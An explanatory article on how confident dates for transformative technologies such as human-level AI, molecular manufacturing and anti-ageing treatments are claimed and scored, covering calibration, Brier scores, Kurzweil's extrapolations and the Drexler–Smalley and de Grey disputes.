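# Confident dates for transformative technologies and what experts and calibration research say about them

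## What a dated forecast claims and how it is scored

A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will reach a stated milestone. People have published timelines for fusion power, driverless cars, treatments that slow ageing, machines that build objects atom by atom (molecular manufacturing) and artificial intelligence that can do any job a person can. Many of these would be transformative technologies, meaning that people expect them to change the economy or human life as much as electricity or agriculture did. The dates matter to governments, investors and students choosing a field.

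An advocate is a person or organisation that promotes a technology, or warns that it is close, and publicly predicts when it will arrive. A specialist is an active researcher in the field the technology depends on. One person can be both. Advocates often predict with near certainty that the technology will arrive within a stated number of years, while most specialists give later dates, wide ranges or no date. Judging between them requires knowing what each has claimed, and a date alone leaves out most of the claim.

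### A spread of probability over years

Forecasters almost always spread their probability for a technology's arrival over many years. Suppose that in 2026 an advocate and a specialist discuss the same hypothetical machine. The advocate gives a 95% chance that it will exist by the end of 2035. The specialist gives 10% by the end of 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2120.

The specialist's median forecast is 2050, the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The 80% range runs from 2030 to 2120, with a 10% chance of arrival before 2030 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2120 or never. The most likely single year is in the early 2030s, because the cumulative probability rises fastest between 2030 and 2035, at about four percentage points a year. A reporter could therefore get either "about 2033" or "2050" from the same forecast, depending on whether they ask for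 the most likely year or the median.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, complained of this confusion in news coverage of its scenario "AI 2027". The group had set the scenario in 2027 because it considered that the most likely year. When the scenario was published in April 2025, two of the group's forecasters had medians of 2028 and 2031 for artificial general intelligence. Several outlets implied that the group had been confident of 2027, then compared that most likely year with newer medians, which made the change of view look larger than it was.

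Words for probability cause as much trouble in forecasts as dates do. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, while colleagues who had agreed to the same wording had meant anything from 20% to 80%. Kent then proposed a scale on which "probable" stands for about 75%, "almost certain" for about 93% and "certain" for 100%. A later survey, reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that readers broadly agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed a good deal about many other expressions.

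On Kent's scale, "probably by 2035" leaves a one-in-four chance of a miss, and "certainly by 2035" leaves none. "By 2035" alone could mean either, or it could give a median date. Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for cases in which the analyst could give no odds, so "possible by 2035" commits the speaker to almost nothing. The advocate in the example has at least given a number, 95%, which is a strong claim.

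### What counts as arrival

The milestone also needs a precise definition. "Fusion power works" might mean that a reactor gives out more energy than it takes in, or that a power station sells fusion electricity at a competitive price, and decades could separate the two. A resolution criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether a forecast came true. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, tells question writers to define every term, name an authoritative source, state an explicit cut-off date and plan for the source ceasing publication. It also recommends a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant could say definitely that the event had or had not happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, but a question about whether the US will lose first place in a named ranking of national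 economies before 2050 would pass.

Even on Metaculus, where questions are written carefully, about 8% are annulled, with no answer either way, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Informal predictions in interviews and books have no resolution rule, and the person who made one can usually find a reading on which it came true. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) thought that timelines for advanced AI probably lose value because they concern abstract and poorly defined milestones.

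A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens, such as a given level of funding. If the funding never comes, the forecast has neither succeeded nor failed, and a fair scorer leaves it out. A condition can also make the overall claim sound stronger than it is. Suppose the advocate's 95% applies only if a government pays for a large programme, the chance of that is 40%, and without the programme the chance of arrival by 2035 is 10%. The overall chance is then 0.4 × 95% plus 0.6 × 10%, or 44%, but headlines tend to report the 95% without the condition. Forecasters can also misuse a condition by adding it after the date has passed, and the only protection is to have it in writing beforehand.

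### Calibration and overconfidence

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the standard definition of calibration, which is that over the long run, of all the statements to which a well-calibrated person gives a certain probability, that proportion turns out true. For example, a forecaster is calibrated at the 80% level if 80% of the claims they make at 80% come true. They are overconfident at that level if only 70% come true, and underconfident if 95% do. Likewise, 80% of a calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges should contain the true value.

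*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three failings that people call "overconfidence", using examples from a ten-question quiz. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes he got five answers right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high, as when a student thinks she came top of the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, their beliefs were too precise. These failings don't always occur together. In Moore and Healy's experiment, harder quizzes led people to overestimate their scores but rank themselves too low.

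Overprecision matters most for dates, because forecasters usually give a range of years too narrow for what they know. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, attributes this to people not spreading their probability widely enough to cover their uncertainty about where its centre should be. An advocate with a good argument for 2032 as the central date may still be unsure whether the argument is sound, and that doubt should widen the range. Overplacement may help explain why an advocate dismisses the specialists, but it does not affect how a date is scored.

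Moore and Healy point out that overestimation and overprecision amount to the same thing on a single yes-or-no claim, because being too sure of an answer also means overrating one's chance of being right. "95% by 2035" alone doesn't show whether the advocate's whole distribution is too early or just too narrow, but a median and a range would. People who expect a technology to arrive late can also be overconfident. A specialist who says that a machine will certainly not exist before 2100 has also given an extreme probability, and needs equally good grounds for it.

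### Scoring a single forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasting in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the average, over many forecasts, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, and higher scores are worse. Brier added the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scale ran from 0 to 2. Most people now count only one of them, which gives a scale from 0 to 1.

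For the invented machine the sums are short.

| Outcome | Advocate (95% by 2035) | Specialist (30% by 2035) |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives by the end of 2035 | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| It does not | (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The advocate will score either almost perfectly or almost as badly as possible, and the specialist will score somewhere in between. The advocate can expect the better score if the true chance of arrival is above 62.5%, halfway between the two forecasts, and the specialist can if it is below.

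Because the gap is squared, forecasters worsen their expected score by exaggerating. Brier wrote that someone who forecasts only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Suppose the advocate privately believes 70% but says 95% to get attention. Given that belief, the expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.27.

### Why one outcome is not enough

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose an advocate gives a 95% chance that the machine will arrive by the end of 2035. If it doesn't, the advocate's score is very poor, but a perfectly calibrated person who says 95% is still wrong one time in twenty, and this may be one of those times. If the machine arrives in 2034, that doesn't show 95% was the right number, since a forecaster who said 60% would also have thought its arrival more likely than not. Lichtenstein and colleagues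 illustrate this with a probability of 0.7. One false statement does not invalidate it, but if a judge gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong with the judge's assessments.

The single outcome is still some evidence about which number was better for this machine. A miss is fourteen times as probable if the specialist's figure is right (70%) as it is if the advocate's is (5%), while a hit is only about three times as probable on the advocate's figure as on the specialist's. A miss is therefore stronger evidence than a hit. Neither outcome is much evidence about whether the advocate is calibrated, meaning that their 95% claims come true 95% of the time.

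Suppose the advocate and the specialist each make such a forecast for twenty unrelated technologies, the advocate always giving 95% and the specialist 30%. Their average Brier scores depend on how many of the technologies arrive on time.

| Arrivals out of twenty | Advocate's average score | Specialist's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

If nineteen of the technologies arrive, the advocate is calibrated and the specialist was far too cautious. If six arrive, the specialist is calibrated and the advocate was far too confident. If ten arrive, the advocate was badly overconfident and the specialist's probabilities were too low. Someone who had said 50% every time would then have scored 0.25, better than either of them.

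Luck can explain much less here. A calibrated advocate would see four or more misses out of twenty less than 2% of the time, and ten or more about once in 90 million. Moderate forecasts are harder to check. A calibrated specialist should expect six arrivals, but anything from three to nine would be unremarkable. A specialist who should have been saying 40% would also see three to nine arrivals about three times in four. Telling two good forecasters apart takes even more questions. In simulations, *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* found that even a hundred questions often failed to distinguish a perfect forecaster from a slightly noisy one.

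Forecasting skill also involves more than good calibration. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on the original scale. The actual forecasts, which gave high chances on some occasions and low ones on others, scored better, at 0.19. Lichtenstein and colleagues set out a later formula that splits the score into three parts. It starts with how unpredictable the events were, adds a penalty for poor calibration, and subtracts a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The advocate and the specialist get none of that credit because they repeat one number twenty times.

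People who forecast technologies rarely get enough results for the twenty-forecast test. A weather forecaster gets twenty results in three weeks, while someone who dates technologies ten years ahead may get a handful in a career. Those results are also seldom independent. An advocate who overrates the pace of computing will be wrong about every technology that depends on it, so twenty misses may reflect a single mistake. Researchers get around the shortage by pooling many people's forecasts, but Lichtenstein and colleagues note that pooling can hide differences between individuals, and that if the pool covers only a few events, one surprising event can distort the result for everybody.

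### Early, wrong and overconfident

Suppose the machine arrives in 2038. The advocate's claim that it would arrive by 2035 was wrong by three years, but the advocate was overconfident only if the evidence available in 2026 didn't justify 95% confidence. If the advocate had said 40%, there would be little to criticize, even with the same arrival date. An advocate who says 95% on weak evidence is overconfident even if the machine arrives in 2034 and the claim proves right.

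Scoring a forecast at a single deadline cannot distinguish a near miss from a large one, since the advocate gets the same penalty of 0.9025 whether the machine arrives in 2038 or never. Averaging the penalties over several deadlines can. Suppose the advocate also gives 99% by 2040 and 99% by 2050. If the machine arrives in 2038, the advocate averages 0.30 over the three dates and the specialist 0.23, which is fairly close. If it has not arrived by 2050, the advocate averages 0.95 and the specialist 0.17. An advocate who is a few years early may have understood the technology well but misjudged the pace, and the forecast would still have been useful to a listener who planned for the late 2030s.

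A forecast can be scored only once the outcome is known, but a person who hears "95% by 2035" in 2026 has to decide whether to invest, legislate or change career up to nine years before that. They usually don't have twenty earlier forecasts from the same speaker to check, so they have to judge how much to believe the date from the argument for it, the objections of people who work in the field, and how similar claims have fared.

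## The case for naming a date

Advocates of very different technologies defend their dates with much the same argument:

1. Physics permits the technology.
2. A path of known steps leads to it.
3. Progress along that path has a measurable rate.
4. The money and people will be there to keep it going.

Advocates of naming a date argue that if nothing in nature forbids a technology, and engineers have long been solving similar problems at a steady pace, anyone can work out roughly what year it should arrive from how much progress remains and how fast it is being made. They don't think this requires knowing today how engineers will solve every remaining problem. In their view, an expert who accepts these premises but won't give a year is refusing to do a simple calculation.

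### Kurzweil's extrapolation

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who spent decades on speech recognition and related problems and later worked at Google, gave the fullest version of this case in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that progress speeds up because engineers use each generation of tools to design the next, while most forecasters expect it to continue at its recent pace. One of his examples is the human genome project. Critics pointed out that at its early scanning speeds the project would take thousands of years, but the researchers finished slightly ahead of their fifteen-year schedule.

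Kurzweil extrapolates the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, after inflation. He plotted 49 machines from the twentieth century and found that this number doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. Any one kind of hardware eventually reaches its limits, and he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. But he counted five successive kinds, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and whenever one slowed down, another took over. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next.

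His mathematical model starts from two assumptions. Computing power per dollar rises in proportion to what engineers know about building computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power they have to work with. Together these give ordinary exponential growth. He then added that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise. The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century machines is:

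calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^x, where x = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The exponent x is −5 for 1900, 9.4 for 2000 and 16 for 2023.

To get dates from the curve, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The curve reaches that figure around 2023. It reaches his estimate for the whole human race, 10 billion times as much, around 2049.

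The date hardly depends on the brain estimate, which is a strength of the method because that estimate is very rough. The growth rate matters far more. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), an independent study by an economist, found that performance had grown by an average of 55% a year since 1940 and by over 30% a year since 1900. The last two rows of this table start from the value of Kurzweil's curve in 2001 and apply those rates from then on.

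| Assumption | When $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's curve and brain estimate | about 2023 |
| Kurzweil's curve, but the brain does 100 times more | about 2030 |
| Kurzweil's brain estimate, steady growth of 55% a year | about 2036 |
| Kurzweil's brain estimate, steady growth of 30% a year | about 2059 |

### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil calls fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence. In an interview for Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that many observers accepted his hardware forecast but that the software was more controversial.

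In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil lowered the brain estimate to 10¹⁶ and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2020. He expected the software to come from studying the brain. Scanner resolution was doubling roughly every year, researchers already had models of a couple of dozen brain regions, and he thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. That would put human-level AI at the end of the decade. Specifically, he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass a Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and cannot tell which is which. He first published this date in 1999 and kept it in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He has a bet on it with Mitch Kapor, under rules that he says make the test much harder than usual.

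Kurzweil took the 2020 hardware date from a curve, but getting from there to 2029 required a good deal of judgement. Better scanners help, but nobody had established how good a scan or a model would have to be for a programmer to build a mind from it. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument step by step and objects that Kurzweil expects software to develop fast but doesn't measure its pace in years or compare it with the hardware's.

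Kurzweil defines the singularity as the point at which technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. He estimates its date by comparing new computers with all living human brains, which together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his calculation, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, so one year's new computers will match the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil does not consider that change profound enough to be the singularity. He sets the date at 2045 because he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, which would give one year's new computers a billion times humanity's capacity.

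The curve gives no reason to set the threshold at a billion. AI Impacts found it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough. The date also depends on growth continuing to accelerate. Kurzweil's figure for 2030 is a thousand brains, or 10¹⁹ calculations per second, for $1,000, which is higher than the figure in the reconstruction. Even from there, reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 takes 23 doublings in fifteen years, or one about every eight months. It would take until about 2053 at the pace he reported in 2005, one doubling a year, and until about 2061 at the pace he reported in 2024, one every sixteen months.

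### Why a stated date might speed the work

Aubrey de Grey, who studies the biology of ageing, has a practical argument for naming dates that does not depend on a curve. Many specialists dispute the programme he promotes for repairing the molecular and cellular damage of ageing. In 2005 he argued that politicians consider how feasible a goal is as well as how desirable, and that his colleagues were failing to make the case for feasibility. The US National Institute on Aging was getting about 3% of the federal medical research budget, a share that had not grown in ten years. He estimated that ageing kills around 100,000 people a day, so he thought that reluctance to discuss ambitious treatments might itself be causing deaths.

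Private donors react the same way, de Grey said in Green Prophet's *Why Scientists Don't Make Predictions* (2025). They ask how soon the work will produce results, and a scientist who replies that research is unpredictable seems to expect failure. De Grey recommends a modest prediction of a 50% chance of reaching a stated goal in a stated time for a stated amount of money. By his figure of 110,000 deaths a day, funding that brought the defeat of ageing forward by one month would save about 3.3 million lives.

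In The Rational Argumentator's *The Quest for Indefinite Life III*, de Grey described a "triangular log-jam" in which scientists keep quiet about ambitious work for fear of losing their grants, public funders avoid it because voters think it hopeless, and voters think it hopeless because scientists keep quiet. He also argued that experts in medical fields have a duty to give their best guess, even one they can't defend rigorously, because people plan their lives around it. To colleagues who thought it irresponsible to raise hopes, he replied that experts who stay silent can mislead a pessimistic public just as badly. In an excerpt in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey in EMBO Reports*, he says that having a plausible plan "turns the irresponsibility the other way around".

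His own timeline follows his advice fairly well. The first milestone was to extend the remaining life of two-year-old mice from about one year to an average of three. With adequate funding, he expected this to take ten years, almost certainly more than seven and very likely no more than twenty. He expected comparable treatment for people to take another fifteen years, but said it could take as many as a hundred, since he might be as wrong about ageing as President Nixon had been about cancer in 1971.

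De Grey is right that silence does harm, but his argument for why scientists should publish a date isn't evidence that the date is accurate. If donors give more when told "ten years" than "thirty", a fundraiser has a motive to say ten. The money may also come out of other research that would have saved more lives. De Grey's evidence that dates attract money is mostly his own experience with donors, which is some evidence, but weaker than a comparison of appeals with and without dates.

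### Planning for a danger

People preparing for a danger also need some idea of when it will come. Kurzweil thinks the technologies he forecasts could be catastrophic if misused. In 2005 he called for a crash programme to defend against engineered viruses, and in 2024 he argued that anticipating the transition would help make it safe. *Is human aging still mysterious enough to be left only to scientists?* (de Grey et al., 2002) argued that the reversal of human ageing within decades deserved public debate because nobody could rule it out, though it did not claim this was likely.

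Suppose the hypothetical machine of the previous section is dangerous, and a defence against it takes nine years to build. The specialist gives a 30% chance that the machine will exist by the end of 2035. For the defence to be ready by then, work has to start in 2026. If the defence costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage, it is worth starting at any probability above 5%. The specialist and the advocate should therefore both start now, although their median dates are many years apart. If an expert gives no probabilities, the planner cannot do this calculation, and a government that waits is in effect betting that the machine will arrive late.

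This argument supports spreading probability over a range of dates, and a single confident date can do harm. A planner who was sure the machine would arrive in 2030 would reject the nine-year defence as too late, even though the specialist's figures give the defence a 70% chance of being ready in time.

### How strong each premise is

Advocates usually have good reason to claim that physics permits the technology. For AI, the evidence is the human brain, a physical system that already does what the machine is supposed to do. For aging, De Grey compares the body to a vintage car, which runs for as long as its owner maintains it. But physics also permits many things that nobody will ever build at an affordable cost, so this premise gives little basis for naming a date.

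The claim that the steps are known is weaker, because some of the steps are unsolved problems. De Grey's plan for humans requires extremely safe gene therapy, both to add new genes and to correct existing ones. In 2001 Kurzweil thought the most practical way to scan a brain in full detail would be to send in billions of robots the size of blood cells, which he expected by about 2030. A list of known steps also omits any that nobody has discovered yet, which makes the remaining work look smaller than it is. Kurzweil accepts this about short-range forecasts, which he thinks are often too optimistic because people "leave out necessary details".

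The claim of a measurable rate has excellent support in computing. Nordhaus found improvement by a factor of at least a trillion over the twentieth century. But he found only about a tenfold gain in the century before the Second World War, followed by a sudden acceleration. At an even pace, Kurzweil's doubling every three years from 1910 would have given a thousandfold gain by 1940. If Nordhaus is right, the trend broke sharply, and extrapolating from 1935 would not have predicted the break. The later figures also don't show the growth rate still rising. In Kurzweil's 2024 account, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, while yearly doubling would have given about 260,000 times as much.

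Even if a trend is predictable, the date of a particular milestone may not be. Asked how anyone can predict technology when single projects are so unpredictable, Kurzweil compared it to a gas, in which nobody can follow one molecule but the laws of thermodynamics describe the whole very reliably. The comparison works well for the price of computing, because thousands of projects contribute to it and one failure hardly matters. It doesn't justify a date for human-level AI if that depends on a few particular discoveries, since there would be too few for early and late results to average out.

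Whether a technology will attract the money and people it needs depends heavily on the field. Kurzweil assumes in his model that spending will rise, which looks reasonable for AI. He reports that companies worldwide invested $189 billion in AI in 2022, thirteen times as much as a decade earlier. De Grey has to make his forecast conditional on adequate funding, which he complains has not arrived.

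### Combining the premises

The date is reliable only if all four premises hold. If each is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A listener can therefore find every premise convincing and still have reason to think that the argument will probably fail. If each premise is 90% likely, the chance rises to 66%. To claim 95% confidence, an advocate needs each premise to be almost 99% likely.

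This multiplication is misleading if the premises are correlated. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, agreed with the bioethicist Leon Kass that modest success in science often spurs people to advances well beyond what they expected, and he expects success in mice to set off a "War on Aging" with far more funding. If the truth of the other three premises raised the chance of funding from 80% to 95%, the total would rise from 41% to 49%. In the extreme case where the premises are either all true or all false, it would be 80%. Correlation can also lower the total, for example if rapid progress frightens governments into restricting the technology. If no two premises ever failed together, the total would be only 20%.

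It is also misleading if the technology could arrive by another route. In 2005 Kurzweil expected the software for human-level AI to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. In 2024 he credited the recent breakthroughs to neural networks with many layers. A researcher had described that idea to him in 1964, and it became practical in the 2010s, once computing was cheap enough. In 2001 he had mentioned training neural networks as a possible route, but a forecaster who looked only at the schedule for brain scanning would have missed it. If there is a 30% chance that another route delivers the technology on time when the main argument fails, the overall chance rises from 41% to about 59%.

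Critics can misuse the method as well, by dividing the path into more and more steps. Ten independent steps with an 80% chance each give an 11% chance of overall success, and with enough steps any technology looks impossible. A fair calculation uses the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded, then adds the chance of reaching the technology another way. Those probabilities are matters of judgement, and specialists usually know the most about whether the known steps are enough.

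## Why specialists objected: molecular manufacturing and ageing

Specialists who decline to name a date often accept that the technology may be possible. They doubt that anyone knows the steps between today's laboratory results and the finished technology well enough to say how long they will take. If nobody knows the steps, nobody can measure the progress that advocates use to calculate their dates.

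Molecular manufacturing and the treatment of ageing both led to public disputes of this kind in the early 2000s. In each, people argued at once about whether the goal was possible, whether the advocate's plan would reach it, and whether the evidence justified the date. Answering one of these questions seldom settles another, because a goal may be reachable even if the best-known plan for it fails, and a plan that works might take ten years or a hundred.

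### Drexler's proposal and the dates attached to it

The American engineer Eric Drexler made molecular manufacturing famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He described "assemblers", tiny mobile machines that would bond atoms together and could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". In a more technical book, *Nanosystems*, he described a more specific version, a factory whose machinery would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom.

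According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that investigated the field in about 2015, Drexler proposed devices that would each carry out more than a million operations a second, and a factory that would build a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). A kilogram of carbon holds about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so if each operation added one atom, the factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once. Drexler expected to reach such numbers by having factories build more factories, doubling their number in under three hours.

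In August 2003 Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, wrote that there was "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and that it might take only ten years. He was mainly warning governments to prepare for an arms race, terrorism and a black market in nanofactories. Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) summarises his reasons for expecting the technology, which were that it would be immensely useful and was getting easier to develop. Neither reason gives a number of years, and Phoenix had no measured trend for nanofactories comparable to Kurzweil's doubling time for computing.

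About twelve years later, Phoenix and Drexler told Open Philanthropy that it might be possible to develop the technology within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on an approach. They had the shortest timelines of the five people interviewed. The field had neither the investment nor the agreement, so this later forecast can't be counted as wrong.

Mainstream nanotechnology had its own timetable. The roadmap in Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future* has the same four stages that the US government's nanotechnology programme used. It starts with passive materials after 2000, such as the zinc oxide particles in sunscreen. Active structures follow from 2005, systems of many components from about 2010, and "molecular nanosystems" after 2015–2020. In this last stage, single molecules would work as devices, much as proteins do in cells, and might make tiny robots and anti-ageing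 treatments possible. These systems are not Drexler's factories. The forecast sounds more cautious than Phoenix's "within three decades", but it is less informative because it sets no latest date, so nobody can ever show that it failed.

### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, became Drexler's best-known critic. In a September 2001 *Scientific American* article, he argued that assemblers could not work, and he answered the question of how soon such robots would appear with "the simple answer is never". During a chemical reaction, he wrote, some five to fifteen atoms move together in a space about a nanometre across. An assembler would need a finger for each atom to control the reaction, but the fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be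 too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger that moved it.

Drexler answered in open letters in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between the two men that December. Drexler said his designs neither had nor needed such fingers. A tool would hold one reactive molecule and bring it to a chosen site, where it would react through ordinary chemistry. He pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells by joining molecules in a programmed order without gripping every atom.

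Smalley accepted the example but said that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, where chemists can't make steel or silicon crystals. He thought that without water and enzymes to guide a reaction, pushing two molecules together would not produce the intended result. Drexler replied that his factories would control reactions without enzymes, by holding the molecules in position. Smalley concluded that Drexler was still in "a pretend world where atoms go where you want".

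Smalley's argument about fingers ruled out a design that Drexler said he had never proposed. Smalley's later objection matters more, because Drexler's plan does depend on using mechanical positioning in place of solvents and catalysts. The two men could not settle by letter whether this would work, though chemists could test it one reaction at a time. None of Open Philanthropy's interviewees suggested that the exchange was conclusive, and the organisation knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation.

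Smalley's "never" went well beyond his argument. He had given reasons to doubt one kind of machine, but an impossibility claim has to cover every design anyone might try. If "the simple answer is never" means a probability near zero, it is as extreme as Phoenix's "very little doubt".

### What the official reviews concluded

At the request of the US Congress, a National Research Council committee assessed molecular manufacturing in its 2006 review of the government's nanotechnology programme. According to Open Philanthropy, the four-page assessment identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. But the committee wrote that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies that molecular manufacturing systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments to connect Drexler's theoretical models to laboratory results.

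This is the most defensible version of the specialists' objection. The committee said that nobody had the measurements needed to predict how molecular manufacturing would perform. Without them, there was no basis for "within three decades" or any later date. The committee did not say the technology was impossible, and it proposed a way to get the measurements.

Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, reporting that it had found "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed journals. Open Philanthropy found that only two pages of the society's report dealt with the subject. Those pages cited the letters between Drexler and Smalley, a paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of one Harvard chemist, and they seemed to be about Drexler's mobile assemblers of 1986 rather than his later factory. A lack of published evidence is a weak reason to doubt that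 something is possible when hardly anyone has been funded to look for that evidence.

The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible in principle, but they disagreed about how to achieve it. Drexler, the physicist Richard Jones and the scientist Adam Marblestone favoured a "soft" route, starting from biological molecules that fold themselves into shape. The physicist Philip Moriarty preferred a "hard" route that uses microscope tips to place atoms one at a time. Jones also doubted that soft machines could ever build the hard ones Drexler wanted, a step Drexler's whole plan depends on. Jones, Marblestone and Moriarty all thought a version powerful enough to change society was more than a decade away.

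Drexler blamed the slow progress on the lack of agreement about feasibility and methods. Jones thought progress was slow because the science was hard, though he accepted that ambitious projects had trouble getting grants. These explanations imply different dates, because a well-funded programme could move quickly if Drexler is right, but money would help much less if Jones is right. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years would make the field significantly larger, but he did not say it would produce a factory.

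### Where molecular manufacturing stands in 2026

As of December 2026, nobody has built a nanofactory, but researchers have the starting points of both routes. On the soft route, they fold DNA into designed three-dimensional shapes (DNA origami). On the hard route, they move single atoms with scanning microscopes, as IBM's researchers did decades ago to spell out the company's name on a surface. Most of the steps that the specialists said nobody could date lie between these techniques and a machine that makes kilogram-scale objects.

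Phoenix's ten years ended in 2013, but he had said only that it might be that soon. His stronger claim, of arrival within three decades, remains open until August 2033. If "very little doubt" meant 93%, Kent's figure for "almost certain", and Phoenix spread it evenly over the thirty years, he would have given about a 72% chance of arrival by now. A sceptic who gave 30% for the whole period, spread the same way, would have given 23%. The absence of a nanofactory is therefore nearly three times as probable on the sceptic's figures as on Phoenix's, which is evidence against him, but not overwhelming. Someone who accepted Phoenix's 93% in 2003 could still give about 75% for arrival by the deadline, and the sceptic would give about 9%.

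The lack of intermediate machines is stronger evidence against the claim than the years that have passed. Open Philanthropy's interviewees, including Phoenix, thought a dangerous capability was extremely unlikely to surprise close observers unless someone developed it in secret. If the technology were on course for 2033, simpler programmable factories should probably be appearing by now. The claim could still come true, but 75% looks far too high.

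### De Grey's programme for ageing

Phoenix also worked with Aubrey de Grey to calculate how fast anti-ageing treatments would have to improve. De Grey calls his programme SENS (Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence). *Time to talk SENS* (de Grey, Ames and colleagues, 2002) sets out the reasoning behind it. The chemistry that keeps a body alive also produces toxins, which cause damage. The body can't repair all of it, and what remains builds up until it causes disease. Reducing the toxins would delay this only modestly, so SENS aims to repair the damage. By 2004 de Grey had sorted the damage into seven categories and proposed a therapy for each.

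De Grey's claim that people now alive could live to 1,000 rests on a further argument. He noted that at the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine lowered the risk at every age by 10% a year, the two changes would almost cancel out (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), and a person's risk would stop rising as they got older. He called this rate of progress "escape velocity". The first treatments would only need to keep people healthy until better ones arrived. But the argument gives no date for those first treatments, on which all the later dates depend.

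De Grey gave different dates in different places. In June 2004 he wrote in a scientific journal that, with perhaps $100 million a year, there was a high probability of reaching his mouse milestone within ten years, and that treatments for people would probably take at least 25. Six months later he said that SENS should be working in humans in 20 years, according to Kurzweil Library's *'We will be able to live to 1,000'* (2004), a summary of a BBC article. That meant 2024, five years before the earliest date he had thought likely in June. The summary may have dropped a qualification, but many readers would have seen only the shorter version.

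In *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006) he was again more careful, writing that SENS "may be sufficiently feasible" to prevent death from old age within decades. His 2007 book, excerpted in Edge's *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, gives an example in which scientists rejuvenate mice in 2016 and humans in 2031. He introduces both years with "suppose", so they illustrate his argument and are not quite forecasts.

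### The statement by 28 gerontologists

In November 2005 Huber Warner and 27 other scientists who study ageing replied to de Grey in *EMBO Reports*, a biology journal. They objected that none of his proposed treatments had ever extended the life of any organism, and accused him of presenting unsupported proposals as scientific ideas. In the best-known passage, they wrote that the idea of a SENS research programme reversing ageing within our lifetime was "so far from plausible that it commands no respect at all" among informed scientists.

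That sentence doesn't separate the three questions. The authors could have meant that nobody could ever reverse ageing, that SENS was the wrong way to do it, or only that it would take longer than a lifetime. Their evidence supported the doubts about the plan and the date, but the lack of animal results did not show that reversing ageing was impossible.

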